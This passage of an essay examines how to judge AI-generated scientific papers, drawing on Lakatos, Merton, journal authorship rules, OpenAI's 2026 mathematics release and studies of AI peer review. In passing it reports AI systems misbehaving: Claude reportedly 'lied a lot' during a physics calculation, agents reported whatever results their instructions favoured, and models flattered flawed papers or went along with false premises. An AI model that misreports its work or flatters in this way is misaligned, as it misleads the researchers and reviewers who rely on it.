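Getting the same numbers from the same data confirms the calculation, but the conclusion may still be wrong. Many of the formulaic papers on American health data would probably pass this check, since their data are real and their regressions are standard. A better test uses data that the author left out. One of the papers linking an inflammation index to diabetes used only the last few years of the survey. Anyone can download the earlier years and run the same regression on them in an afternoon. If the link disappears, it may be peculiar to the years the author chose.

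Checking a laboratory result requires a new experiment, which can take months. King says that "nature is honest", meaning that the physical world doesn't try to deceive scientists. A second laboratory that repeats a measurement therefore doesn't have to trust the first author, or even know whether the author was human. Cold fusion failed this check in 1989, when other laboratories tried to repeat the result.

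Theoretical physicists often have neither a new experiment nor a proof checker to test a result. They could write some of their derivations in Lean, but Lean would not check whether they had calculated the right quantity. The dispute over the physicist Steve Hsu's article in *Physics Letters B* is mainly about that question. Hsu announced in 2025 that the article's main idea had come from GPT-5.

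The article is about whether physicists can make quantum mechanics nonlinear without violating special relativity. In the standard theory, adding two solutions of the equations gives another solution, which is not true in a nonlinear theory. Oppenheim's first objection, in *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), was that Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had answered the question in 1990 by showing that nonlinear versions would allow faster-than-light signals. The article cites them without explaining what it adds to their work. A reader who checked the references could have found this problem without redoing any of the mathematics.

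Oppenheim at first thought the article was merely unnecessary, but on a closer look he found that its criterion tests for the wrong property. It detects non-local theories, in which what happens in one place depends directly on conditions somewhere else. These theories conflict with relativity whether or not they are nonlinear. A theory that is nonlinear but local passes the criterion, although the article is supposed to test exactly that kind of theory. Oppenheim did not dispute the algebra, so a proof checker might have accepted every line. The mismatch resembles a Lean file that proves a corollary instead of the main theorem.

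Hsu replied in the comments by pointing to a nonlinear theory by the physicists David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran, who, as he understands it, believe their theory escapes the 1990 argument. The theory fails the article's conditions, which Hsu took as a sign that the conditions might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. The disagreement seems to be about whether the theory fails because it is nonlinear or because it is non-local. Hsu also said the question deserved another look from the viewpoint of quantum field theory, even if the earlier results suggest that nonlinearity is very hard to accommodate.

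Woit called the article nonsense. One commenter on *Theoretical Physics Slop* found that harsh, while another thought it accurate for any paper that sets out to show one thing but uses a criterion for something else. Oppenheim gave the article to two AI models of the time. Gemini 3.0 described it as a breakthrough until he mentioned the earlier work, and GPT-5.1 identified that it contributed nothing new, but neither model identified the mismatch. Oppenheim had to find it himself, and few papers get that much attention from an expert. *HEP-TH and AI* reports that arXiv received 49% more papers on high-energy theory in August 2026 than a year earlier.

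An expert who supervises the work can catch errors before they reach the paper. In March 2026 the physicist Matthew Schwartz published an account of using Claude for a research calculation. According to a commenter on *HEP-TH and AI*, Claude could not do the calculation at first, but three months later, by Schwartz's estimate, it was working over 20 times as fast as a good graduate student. The commenter also says that it "lied a lot" and needed a lot of guidance. The paper it wrote was decent to read, so someone who saw only the paper would have had little reason to suspect the earlier false statements.

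Another physicist, Emil Martinec, wrote in the same discussion that Claude makes mistakes "an order of magnitude faster than I can". He asks it to read the background material, describe the task in its own words and draw up a plan, which he then revises. They then work in stages with clear milestones, so that he can correct it before it goes far wrong. An author who works this way can also publish the intermediate results, which lets a reader who knows the field check one stage of the calculation without redoing all of it.

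## Judging the research programme behind the paper

Running a paper's code or checking its proof tests only that paper. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought people should judge the whole series of theories to which a paper belongs. A reader who knows the series can see whether the latest paper goes beyond the earlier ones or only explains away their failures.

### The core and the belt

In his BBC radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), Lakatos took Newton's physics as his main example. Its "hard core" is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The other assumptions behind a prediction, such as the planets' masses and how the atmosphere bends light, form the "protective belt". When a prediction fails, scientists keep the core and change the belt. A "heuristic", or set of methods, suggests what to try next, such as the search for an unseen planet that led to the discovery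 of Neptune.

Lakatos thought scientists were right to protect the core in this way, because every theory conflicts with some known facts from the start. Copernicus's theory implied that the nearer stars would seem to shift as the Earth moves round the Sun. Nobody detected the shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after he published.

Since anyone can save any theory by changing the belt, Lakatos asked what each change achieves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, a programme is progressive if each new version predicts something that neither its predecessors nor its rivals predict, and some of these predictions come true. Otherwise, it is degenerating. Lakatos's favourite example of success was Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict a comet's return. Lakatos exaggerated when he said that Halley had calculated the return to the minute, but the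 comet did reappear in 1758, after Newton and Halley had died.

The order of events matters here. Lakatos gave the Copernicans credit for predicting that Venus would show phases like the Moon's, but gave Tycho Brahe's followers none for fitting the phases into their own theory afterwards.

### What practitioners do, and what else must be true

The American philosopher Thomas Kuhn looked at what people can do with a failed prediction. An astronomer whose forecast was wrong could take more measurements or adjust the theory, so he had a puzzle to work on. An astrologer could not use a failure to improve astrology, however skilled he was, and Kuhn concluded that astrology had never been a science. Popper replied that astrologers do solve puzzles, and complained that Kuhn had replaced a rational criterion with a sociological one. The quarrel was partly over the word "puzzles", which, as Hansson's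 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, Popper took to mean minor problems that leave the routine unchanged.

Paul Thagard proposed in 1978 that a theory is pseudoscientific if it has stopped progressing and its practitioners make little effort to solve its problems, don't compare it with its rivals, and pick out the evidence that suits them. Unlike Lakatos, Thagard would not condemn a stagnant field whose members were working hard to revive it. He later replaced this definition with a longer list of criteria. Research agents also make the definition less useful. An agent can compare a theory with ten rivals in an afternoon, so a comparison may still be worth reading, but it no longer shows that the author cared enough to make it.

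George Reisch argued that a field must fit in with the other sciences to count as science. Creationism fails this test because its basic principles conflict with those that connect the established sciences. A reader can apply the test to a single paper by asking which accepted results would have to be wrong if its claim were right, and whether the author mentions them. The test puts new ideas at a disadvantage, and geologists could have used it against Wegener's theory of continental drift. A claim that conflicts with accepted results therefore needs stronger evidence, but the conflict doesn't refute it.

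### Five papers on the chronoflux

For a paper that continues earlier work, Lakatos's criterion comes down to three questions:

1. What did the previous version predict?
2. What did the author change when the prediction failed?
3. Did the change predict anything new, and did that come true?

Suppose the inventor of the chronoflux has a research agent write five papers in ten days.

| Paper | Change to the theory | New prediction | Outcome |
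|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | Gravity on the Earth's surface is one part in 10,000 stronger in January than in July | False; gravimeters would easily have shown it |
| 2 | The Earth's mass screens out the chronoflux | None | Nothing to test |
| 3 | The screening stops above the atmosphere | Satellites will show the January effect | False; laser tracking rules it out |
| 4 | The effect appears only on the scale of galaxies, and its strength differs from one galaxy to the next | None, but it fits the known speeds of stars in ten galaxies | Nothing to test |
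| 5 | An extra equation, which a program found by searching a catalogue of galaxies | Star speeds in 20 galaxies that nobody has measured | True, as a survey shows a month later |

Lakatos distinguished three kinds of ad hoc repair, and the series contains all three. The second paper adds no testable claim to those in the first. The third adds one, but it is false. The fifth makes a correct prediction, but its repair does not draw on the programme's own ideas. Lakatos counted even this as degeneration, because the author has patched the theory instead of developing it. A reader can check whether the repair is independent of those ideas by deleting the chronoflux from the fifth paper. If the extra equation still gives the right speeds, the prediction does not depend on the chronoflux, and the equation may be worth publishing alone.

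The fourth paper is the most likely to mislead, because its theory looks successful in fitting ten galaxies, but the author chose a separate strength for each galaxy to make it fit. Lakatos's colleague Elie Zahar argued that a known fact can count as a prediction if the theorist did not devise the theory's core to explain it. His example was general relativity, which accounts for the drift in Mercury's orbit although Einstein had designed it to solve other problems. Zahar's rule is hard to apply to an agent's paper, because the language model's training data probably covers every well-known fact in the field, and nobody can tell which of them shaped the theory. It is safer to give credit only for predicting measurements made after the paper appeared, and the date on a preprint can establish when that was.

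The series would be progressive if one strength calculated from the theory had fitted all 10 galaxies and then the next 20, and if rival theories had predicted different speeds.

### When a record costs nothing

An author's fifth paper can cite his previous four and refer to "the established chronoflux framework". A crank used to need years to build such a record, and even then he struggled to get anyone else to cite him. With an AI agent, he can produce the papers and citations in days, and can invent a second author who cites the first. The number of papers and the citations between them are therefore no longer signs of progress.

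Lakatos's criterion doesn't depend on the number of papers, so a large volume of them undermines it less than it does most rules of thumb. But when repairing a theory takes little effort, an author can try so many versions that one prediction will probably come true by chance, just as one of 20 comparisons may make a useless drug look effective. If the author publishes only the successful version, it will look like a surprising prediction made at the first attempt. Lakatos insisted that rival programmes' scores "must be recorded and publicly displayed at all times". For research agents, that record has to include unpublished versions.

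A first paper by an unknown author has no record, but the reader can often find the programme it joins. The AI Scientist, for example, works on machine learning, where a reader can look up how earlier versions of a method performed. Those results help the reader judge whether a question is worth pursuing, but they are little help in judging the paper's answer, since good programmes contain plenty of bad papers. Lakatos recommended leniency towards new ideas, because a programme "may take decades" to get going. The reader can be lenient without believing the paper, by noting its predictions and waiting for somebody to test them.

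### More papers in high-energy theory

High-energy theory, which seeks the basic laws of particles and forces, is a good field for comparing the volume of papers with progress. Experiments have given its theorists little guidance since the 1970s, so they judge one another largely by their papers.

In February 2026 Woit overestimated the growth in the field's arXiv submissions because he searched by the date of each paper's latest version, which moved revised older papers into recent months. His search showed 780 submissions for December 2024 and 1,192 for December 2025, and he thought the number had nearly doubled. He reports in an update to *Looks Like it is Happening…* that, by original date, December submissions rose from 815 to 855, about 5%, and January's from 544 to 617, about 13%. The physicist Philip Chang had an AI agent check the first figures, and it confirmed them within minutes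 because it ran the same search. Chang (2026) recounts in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications* that he had the agent count by original date only after he noticed that search option himself.

By the summer, submissions had increased a lot, even counting papers by their original date. In *HEP-TH and AI*, Woit found about a third more submissions over three months than in earlier years, followed by the 49% rise in August. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder had warned in February that such counts are hard to interpret, because arXiv has changed its rules and the number of scientists keeps growing. But growth in the profession can hardly explain a rise of about half in one year. Hossenfelder also expected rejections to rise along with submissions, and if they did, the counts understate the increase.

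Woit saw no sign that the August papers were better or more interesting, "rather the opposite". He had only skimmed them, and he thinks the field had largely collapsed before AI arrived. But Kevin Zhou had a similar impression of particle phenomenology, a neighbouring field that connects theory with experiment. Before he saw any counts, he had noticed fewer interesting papers and more that applied a standard technique to another dataset. His local journal club was struggling to find new papers to discuss.

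Neither of them counted the good papers, and the number may not have fallen. If 20 out of 800 papers a month are worth discussing and the total rises to 1,200, the share worth discussing falls from one in 40 to one in 60. A reader who samples the new papers will think the field has got worse, although it is producing as much good work as before.

The physicists who replied to Woit mostly described gains that a count of papers would not show. One, signing as Zohar, found AI extremely useful for numerical work, but had seen no deep ideas from it and avoided it when he was confused about a concept. Chethan Krishnan said it had made unfamiliar subfields easier to enter, so he now pursues ideas he would once have dropped. Moshe agreed, and hoped that physicists who no longer need to compete for jobs would use it to write better papers instead of more. He also warned that any assessment of the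 tools would be out of date within weeks. An anonymous commenter gave a reason to discount some of this enthusiasm, having found ChatGPT's explanations unenlightening on familiar subjects even though they had seemed knowledgeable on unfamiliar ones.

### A challenge set in advance

Matt von Hippel, who used to do research in high-energy theory and writes the blog 4gravitons, said in advance what AI would have to do to impress him. His old specialty is scattering amplitudes, the quantities physicists use to calculate how likely particles are to collide in a particular way. In March he wrote in 4gravitons' *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You’d Like* (2026) that OpenAI's models had contributed to one paper roughly what a student would, by finding a neat formula and generalizing it. On 7 August, in 4gravitons' *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (2026), he named several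 harder problems. One was to calculate a six-particle amplitude to nine loops, where each extra loop makes the result more precise and the calculation much harder.

By 1 September, people at Anthropic had sent a nine-loop answer from Claude to Lance Dixon, a specialist who was able to validate it. Woit gives the details in *First Concrete Evidence for String Theory* and related posts on his blog, Not Even Wrong. The team had given Claude a one-sentence problem, told it to keep going, and spent between $1,000 and $2,000. Claude appears to have used known methods, and von Hippel writes on his blog, 4gravitons, that the problem has "a clear recipe". In a later post, he nevertheless doubts that AI could have solved it six months earlier. Because von Hippel had published the problem beforehand, nobody could say that Anthropic had picked an easy one after solving it.

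It is harder to say whether the result is progress for the programme, because it doesn't predict an observation. Lakatos developed a version of his criterion for such work while criticising the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. On this version, a programme degenerates if it solves only problems that it created itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap set out to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories and ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Physicists calculate these amplitudes partly in the hope of finding a new formulation of the underlying theory. The nine-loop answer is progress if it helps them find one, but it looks more like degeneration if it serves only as a step towards ten loops.

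AI can also revive an abandoned programme. In October the particle theorist Nathaniel Craig, then visiting OpenAI, posted a 123-page paper written with heavy use of GPT-6 Astra. It extends a 1998 method for defining theories of the weak nuclear force on a grid of points. Woit found only three papers from the past 25 years on extending the method, and wrote in Not Even Wrong that pushing on with a proposal "stalled for good reason" was unlikely to lead anywhere interesting. He may be right, but he is working on his own ideas about the same problem. A programme can also stall because the calculations are too laborious, and in that case an AI could restart it.

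### How long to wait

Feyerabend, in *Consolations for the Specialist*, objected that without a time limit Lakatos's standard has no practical force and is only a "verbal ornament", because a programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to begin a long advance. He argued that any limit would be arbitrary, since "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

A research programme judged to be degenerating can later overtake its rival, as a case from Lakatos's own circle shows. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that the programme explaining group differences in IQ by environment was degenerating compared with the one explaining them by heredity. In 1987 James Flynn showed that people were scoring far higher on IQ tests than their parents and grandparents had. Heredity could not explain this change, and the environmental programme took the lead.

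Lakatos answered that his critics had confused judging a programme with telling scientists what to do. A scientist may stay with a degenerating programme as long as he admits its poor record, because "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk". But Lakatos also wanted journal editors to reject such a scientist's papers and foundations to deny him funding. He conceded that these decisions take common sense and that people will dispute them.

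This answer leaves a difficulty that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry still treats as open. A standard is of little use if it doesn't guide what anyone does, but using it to cut off money and publication may end a programme that would have recovered. Research agents reduce the second danger, at least in theoretical work. If a nine-loop calculation costs under two thousand dollars, someone whom every journal has refused can still afford to keep trying. Recovery would cost far more for a programme that needs a particle accelerator.

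A moderator who must decide today doesn't need a time limit, because she is judging one paper and can decide differently about the next. Lakatos expected papers from a degenerating programme mostly to restate its position or reword it to absorb contrary evidence. The second chronoflux paper does this, and she can refuse it without deciding whether the chronoflux exists. She can refuse the first and third because existing measurements contradict them, and the fourth because its author adjusted the theory to fit each galaxy. For the fifth, she can ask the author to submit the equation without the chronoflux and to report how many equations the program tried.

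She should be more patient with a newcomer whose first paper makes a definite prediction that no existing measurement contradicts, since every programme starts without a record. If she rejects a paper and a later measurement confirms its prediction, the author can resubmit it with that result.

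## Community norms and who answers for a claim

A scientist who resubmits a paper, replies to a critic or withdraws a claim deals with colleagues under rules they all know. Robert Merton thought these shared rules were what characterized science. A research agent can write a paper, but someone still has to reply to critics and handle any necessary resubmission or withdrawal.

### Merton's four norms

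Merton set out the "ethos" of science in 1942. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it consists of four norms:

- Universalism means that scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria they settled beforehand, whoever made it.
- Communism, or common ownership of results, means that findings belong to the whole community. Merton pointed out that patents conflict with this.
- Disinterestedness means that scientific institutions curb the effects of their members' personal and ideological motives.
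- Organised scepticism means that scientists may examine any belief, including those that religions and other institutions hold dear.

Merton meant this as a description of real scientists, and many sociologists later thought it a poor one. *Merton Redux*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that sociologists who went into laboratories from the 1970s onward found scientists clinging to their own ideas and keeping findings secret. The norms better describe what scientists expect of one another. Bright and Heesen (2023), in *To be Scientific is to be Communist*, cite a 2010 survey in which over 75% of scientists endorsed each norm, while no opposing principle had more than about 25% support.

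The philosopher Tom Settle argued in 1971 that science owes its rationality more to the criticism built into its institutions than to the character of individual scientists. Someone who practises magic in a society without writing may be as rational as a modern scientist, but has no colleagues whose job is to find fault. Settle called it "almost a fallacy of division" to demand that every scientist be critically minded, meaning the mistake of assuming that each part of a thing has the properties of the whole.

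On this view, a careless or biased author, human or machine, does limited harm as long as other people check the work. But the checking has to keep up with the writing, and it did not in research on vitamin D and depression, where the careful study received far fewer citations than the simple papers it contradicted.

Disinterestedness also depends on institutions. Fa and Culjak had two agents analyse the vitamin D data, and each reported the result its instructions favoured, even though an agent has no career to advance. A reader should therefore ask what the person who wrote the instructions stood to gain, and whether anyone with a different interest has repeated the analysis.

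### Openness as the criterion

Bright and Heesen propose common ownership as the mark of science. They argue that "scientific" can't just mean "successful", because science needs studies that fail. A careful experiment that finds no effect is still science, and so is Newton's physics, though it has since been superseded. And if "unscientific" meant only "bad", calling Freud's theory unscientific would tell his followers nothing new.

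Bright and Heesen look for a social rule that scientists share across fields. They propose that a claim is scientific if its authors make it properly available to the scientific community and claim no ownership that stops others from using or evaluating it. Meeting this test is a matter of degree. Alchemists who kept secret journals fail it. Cranks share their work eagerly, but Bright and Heesen exclude them too, because their indifference to objections shows that they don't accept the community's right to judge their work.

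The second half of the test is more useful for AI-generated papers. Anyone, including a producer of AI slop, can post a paper with its data and code. A reader learns more by sending the author a specific question about the main result and seeing whether they get a relevant answer.

The standard objection is that the criterion condemns good commercial research. If a drug company runs a faultless trial and reaches the right conclusion but keeps the data to itself, the trial counts as pseudoscience. Bright and Heesen accept this consequence, since they set out to criticise commercial research. They cite evidence that companies publish selectively, design studies to get the answer they want and fund outside researchers who suit them. They add that if companies did less research once they had to share it, governments could nationalise those companies.

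That reply concerns how to organize research, and it doesn't help someone decide whether to believe the trial. Openness and reliability are different properties, and Bright and Heesen acknowledge that sharing a piece of work guarantees nothing about its quality. The company's conclusion may be true, but outsiders have no way to check it. That gives them good reason to withhold belief, but not to call the trial pseudoscience.

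### Knowing what not to read

Nobody can read every paper, even when all of them are open. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, argue that knowing what to leave unread is one of a scientist's important skills. Scientists acquire it through years of face-to-face contact with colleagues, and it lets them reject fringe papers in their field "without too much agonising". Language models have had no such contact, but they usually give the mainstream answer anyway because mainstream writing dominates the internet in technical subjects.

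The sociologist Harry Collins has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists. He and his colleagues asked several models to write up a supposed discovery by the LIGO detectors, the merger of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses with a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Only one or two models noticed that a neutron star cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that the signal's frequency would be too low for LIGO to detect. The test is not quite fair, since the prompt presented the discovery as a fact and asked for a paper. The models may have complied out of sycophancy, and might have caught the errors if asked to look for them.

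The same study also contains evidence in the models' favour. Physicists put eleven questions about gravitational waves and the fine-structure constant to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which is now a year old, and marked the answers between 6 and 10 out of 10. A version set up to trust ten fringe papers scored close to zero. The ordinary model's answer to whether the golden ratio explains the constant was that the resemblance is a coincidence. Moderators need to make the same kind of judgement when someone submits another formula for the constant.

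However, these questions have answers in print, while Collins's argument is about knowledge that scientists pass on mainly in conversation. A fair test, which Collins and colleagues did not run, would give the same new papers to experts and to current models and compare which ones each would skip. Until someone runs it, it seems reasonable to use a model to find objections that the field has already written down, and to ask a specialist about the rest.

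The skill of deciding which papers to skip is also hard to reconcile with universalism, because an expert who leaves a paper unread has not judged it by impersonal criteria. Most geologists of the 1920s would have felt entitled to skip Wegener's work on continental drift.

### Can anyone criticise a paper that nobody can defend?

A critic can be right about a gap in a proof without the author's help. But only someone who understands the work can explain what an ambiguous step was meant to do, and only someone responsible for the work can decide whether to repair or withdraw it. In the dispute over the *Physics Letters B* article, Oppenheim could put his objection to Hsu, who answered with a specific counterexample. Without Hsu, the objection would have gone unanswered, and readers could not have told whether a good answer existed.

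A language model can write a reply to a critic, but its explanation may not match how the original agent reached the result, and nobody has to stand by it. If the critic refutes the reply, the model can produce another as quickly as Barnes blamed gas in the tube.

Journals deal with this by requiring a human author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes recommendations that many medical journals follow. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet four conditions:

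1. contribute substantially to the design of the work, or to its data or their interpretation;
2. draft the text or revise it critically;
3. approve the final version;
4. agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that someone properly investigates any question about its accuracy or integrity.

An agent may well meet the first two conditions, but the fourth is the obstacle. Longwoods' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Technology*, one publisher's adaptation of the ICMJE rules, bars AI tools from authorship because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. It also requires authors to describe their use of AI in both the cover letter and the paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journal editors, took the same position on authorship in 2023.

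An AI agent can rerun a calculation when a critic questions it, perhaps faster than its user could. But accountability also means bearing the consequences of a bad claim. A journal can ask a scientist's university to investigate her, and her colleagues can stop trusting her. These penalties have little equivalent for a program that its user can replace with a newer version.

On a strict reading of the rules, a paper generated from a one-sentence prompt has no eligible author, because the person who typed the prompt and submitted the paper has arguably not contributed substantially to its design, data or interpretation. ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI in January, and a separate new passage requires that all authors be able to review the data behind the results. In collaborations with industry, at least one academic author should have had access to the primary data. Editors may ask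 who had that access, and readers can usefully ask the same of anyone who submits an agent's paper.

Mathematicians expect more than accountability. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) describes their custom that authors understand the argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. Those with important results also travel to give talks and answer questions. Alpöge could not have met this standard for the Riemann hypothesis in November, when he had not yet mastered large parts of his own proof. The Lean check showed that the steps were valid without anyone having to defend them, but a person would still have had to give the talks and answer questions.

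### What OpenAI disclosed in October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers covering 372 open problems, written by a model it had not released. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent.

The company had earlier approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). It has nine unpaid members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. AGMAI gathered over 600 replies from the mathematical community and published its recommendations a week before the release. The table compares these recommendations with the release, as described by OpenAI in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, by Constantin, and by Leech, Fraser and Grietzer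 (2026) in *On mass-produced math*.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| The name of the model | Called it "an internal frontier model" |
| The prompts for each result | Published them for ten results |
| A summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Published ten summaries |
| The time and estimated cost for each result | Gave an average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing |
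| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | Reported that it had tried about 4,000 problems |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Published Lean code for about 42% of the papers |
| A repository that no AI lab controls | Used its own GitHub repository, where every earlier version stays public |
| Funding for human understanding, distributed by independent institutions | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

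AGMAI's first request was that companies stop testing advanced problems on private models, because it feared this would create a "two-tier system". OpenAI continued the tests, saying they help it develop tools for scientists.

How much of this a reader needs depends on the claim. For a theorem, the reader needs only the proof. If Lean has accepted the proof and the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem, the prompts, the cost and the secrecy of the model don't affect whether the theorem is true.

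The number of attempts matters for papers without a formal proof, because even a low error rate across many failed attempts can make a sizable share of the claimed results false. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model solved 335 of the 4,000 problems and wrongly marked 1% of the other 3,665 as solved. About 37 of the 372 claimed results, or one in ten, would be false. OpenAI had said that some unformalized results might have problems. By 10 October it had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) attributes the three withdrawals to a sign error.

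Errors can also spread from one paper to another. One of the most important papers in the release is about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether a single algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. When Leech and colleagues wrote, its 62-page proof depended on two other new results in the release that nobody had confirmed.

Claims about the model need more disclosure than the theorems do. The model's reported success rate, 372 of about 4,000 problems (9%), is an experimental result, and nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment. Publishing the total was still an improvement on August, when OpenAI announced ten results but, as Willison (2026) noted, did not say how many problems it had paid to attempt without success.

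By Bright and Heesen's criterion, the papers are open to scrutiny, but the claims about the model mostly are not. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM 2026) condemned the papers, calling the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urging mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The statement identifies no mathematical error, and under universalism a theorem's origin is no reason to reject it. But AHM has a point about the number of files, because OpenAI decided how many papers to publish in one day and other people have to find the time to read them.

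Organised scepticism costs money, and universities have mostly rewarded mathematicians for proving new theorems. Two weeks after the release, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss how their profession should adapt. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that universities change what they reward and that mathematicians get credit for taking part in large shared projects. If departments follow this advice, a young mathematician could build a career partly on checking and explaining AI-generated proofs.

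### When reviewers fall back on reputation

Most papers will never get that much attention, and a reviewer short of time will look for a quicker sign of quality. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that as good prose stops indicating good research, editors and reviewers may rely more on an author's pedigree and institution. This is a forecast, since their study did not examine how reviewers decide. It is plausible because a chatbot can give an author good prose but not a position at a prestigious university.

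Judging papers by reputation plainly conflicts with universalism, but reputation does carry information. Suppose again that 20 of a moderator's 100 papers are sound, and that 12 of the sound ones and 16 of the unsound ones come from well-known universities. That is 60% of the sound papers and 20% of the unsound ones, so the likelihood ratio is 3, the same as for polish in the earlier example. A paper from a well-known university has a 43% chance of being sound, and any other paper has an 11% chance.

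If the moderator read only the papers from well-known universities, she would miss 8 of the 20 sound ones, and more than half of what she read would still be unsound. The 8 authors she passed over would find it harder to build a reputation, so the next moderator would have less reason to read them. Many of them would be the researchers who gain most from having a language model correct their English.

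An author's own record is fairer evidence than an employer's name. It shows whether other laboratories repeated her earlier results and whether she corrected her mistakes. But that record covers work she did herself, so it is weak evidence about an agent's paper that she only skimmed before submitting. She does have more to lose than a stranger would if the paper is wrong, which gives her a reason to check it.

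The agent may also have a track record. The agents that Lee and colleagues tested differed widely in how often they passed the integrity check. A reviewer who knows which agent produced a paper can use these figures, whether a professor or an amateur used the agent. Journals that require authors to disclose their use of AI could also ask for the system's name and version, so that reviewers have this information.

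Reputation does the least damage when it decides only how soon someone reads a paper. Some preprint servers build it into their entry rules. arXiv, for example, asks newcomers for an endorsement from an established author. Readers can then hold the paper to the same standard as any other, as Hardy did with Ramanujan's formulas.

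## Peer review of AI papers by people and by AI

Once a paper gets past a moderator or editor, reviewers who know the field usually read it and recommend whether to accept it. How much weight their approval deserves depends on its likelihood ratio, whether the reviewers are people or AIs.

### Three papers at a workshop

In a study published in *Nature* in March 2026, Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers by the AI Scientist, a research agent that writes machine learning papers, for peer review at a workshop of the 2025 ICLR conference. The organizers had consented. The workshop collects negative results and accepted 70% of its submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI, but not which ones.

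One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means marginally above the acceptance threshold and 7 means a good paper. The organizers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as planned from the start. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance. People selected the papers but did not edit them. The successful one came from 25 ideas, eight experimental attempts and 24 write-ups, so it shows the system near its best.

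The paper tested whether adding a penalty during training helps a neural network solve unfamiliar arithmetic problems, and reported that it did not. Yamada and colleagues examined the code and found that about 57% of the test problems were also in the training data, so the network could have memorized many of the answers. The paper also credited a 2016 textbook with inventing a type of network that dates from 1997. Its description of the penalty was unclear, and might lead readers to think the penalty acted on the network's hidden states rather than on the inputs to them.

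The team published two of the reviews, and neither mentions the overlap or the wrong citation. One reviewer, who was fairly confident and gave the paper a 7, describes the penalty as acting on the hidden states, which is the misreading the team thought likely. The overlap is hard to detect without the code, but the other two faults were in the text. The team still agreed with the reviewers' verdict, calling the paper borderline for a workshop and not good enough for the main conference. The reviewers' decision was defensible, but they did not notice the faults that matter most to a reader who wants to use the result.

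### A conference for AI authors

Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, describe an online conference they organized in October 2025. Every paper had to have an AI as its first author. Of the 315 submissions, 62 were incomplete. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did the first round of reviewing, each scoring the other 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews. The organizers considered both sets of reviews and accepted 48 papers.

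The three models applied very different standards, with average scores of 2.3 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude and 4.2 from Gemini. On the 79 papers that experts also scored, GPT-5's and Claude's scores differed from the expert's by about one point on average, and Gemini's by 2.7 points. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only their positive results. An editor therefore needs to know which model recommended a paper to interpret the recommendation.

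The models did find real faults. One flagged different values for the same statistic in a paper's text and table, and all three flagged contradictions between another paper's abstract and its contents. But people read only the papers that the models had scored highly, so no one can tell from the conference how many good papers the models rejected.

Authors reported that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage for 23% of the submissions, but for only 15% of the accepted papers. Human involvement may have improved the papers, or better researchers may have chosen to stay involved.

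### What an acceptance is worth

Human reviewers often disagree with one another. In 2021, NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. The second committee accepted 99 of the 206 papers that the first accepted (48%) and 96 of the 558 that the first rejected (17%). If we treat the first committee's decisions as correct, an acceptance by the second has a likelihood ratio of 48 divided by 17, or 2.8.

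Yamada and colleagues used these figures as the human standard for their AI reviewer, which is based on an OpenAI model from 2025. They tested it on ICLR papers too recent to be in the model's training data. The AI reviewer approved 83% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those that ICLR had rejected, a ratio of only 1.6.

The team calls this comparable to human performance because both reviewers have a balanced accuracy of 66%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers and the share of rejected papers that a reviewer gets right. But the AI approved too many papers, while the human committee rejected too many. As a result, the AI's rejections are more informative than its approvals. Its rejections are also stronger evidence against a paper than the human committee's, with a ratio of 0.35 compared with 0.63, where lower is stronger.

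Much of this difference may come from how strict the reviewer is. In a separate trial, telling the AI to reject when unsure cut the share of rejected papers it approved from 45% to 18%, but raised the share of accepted papers it turned down from 15% to 41%. It was then about 3.3 times as likely to approve an accepted paper as a rejected one, a slightly higher ratio than the human committee's. The comparison is rough because the human and AI figures come from different conferences. Both also measure agreement with a committee, and committees reject sound papers that they find dull.

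### What AI reviewers catch and miss

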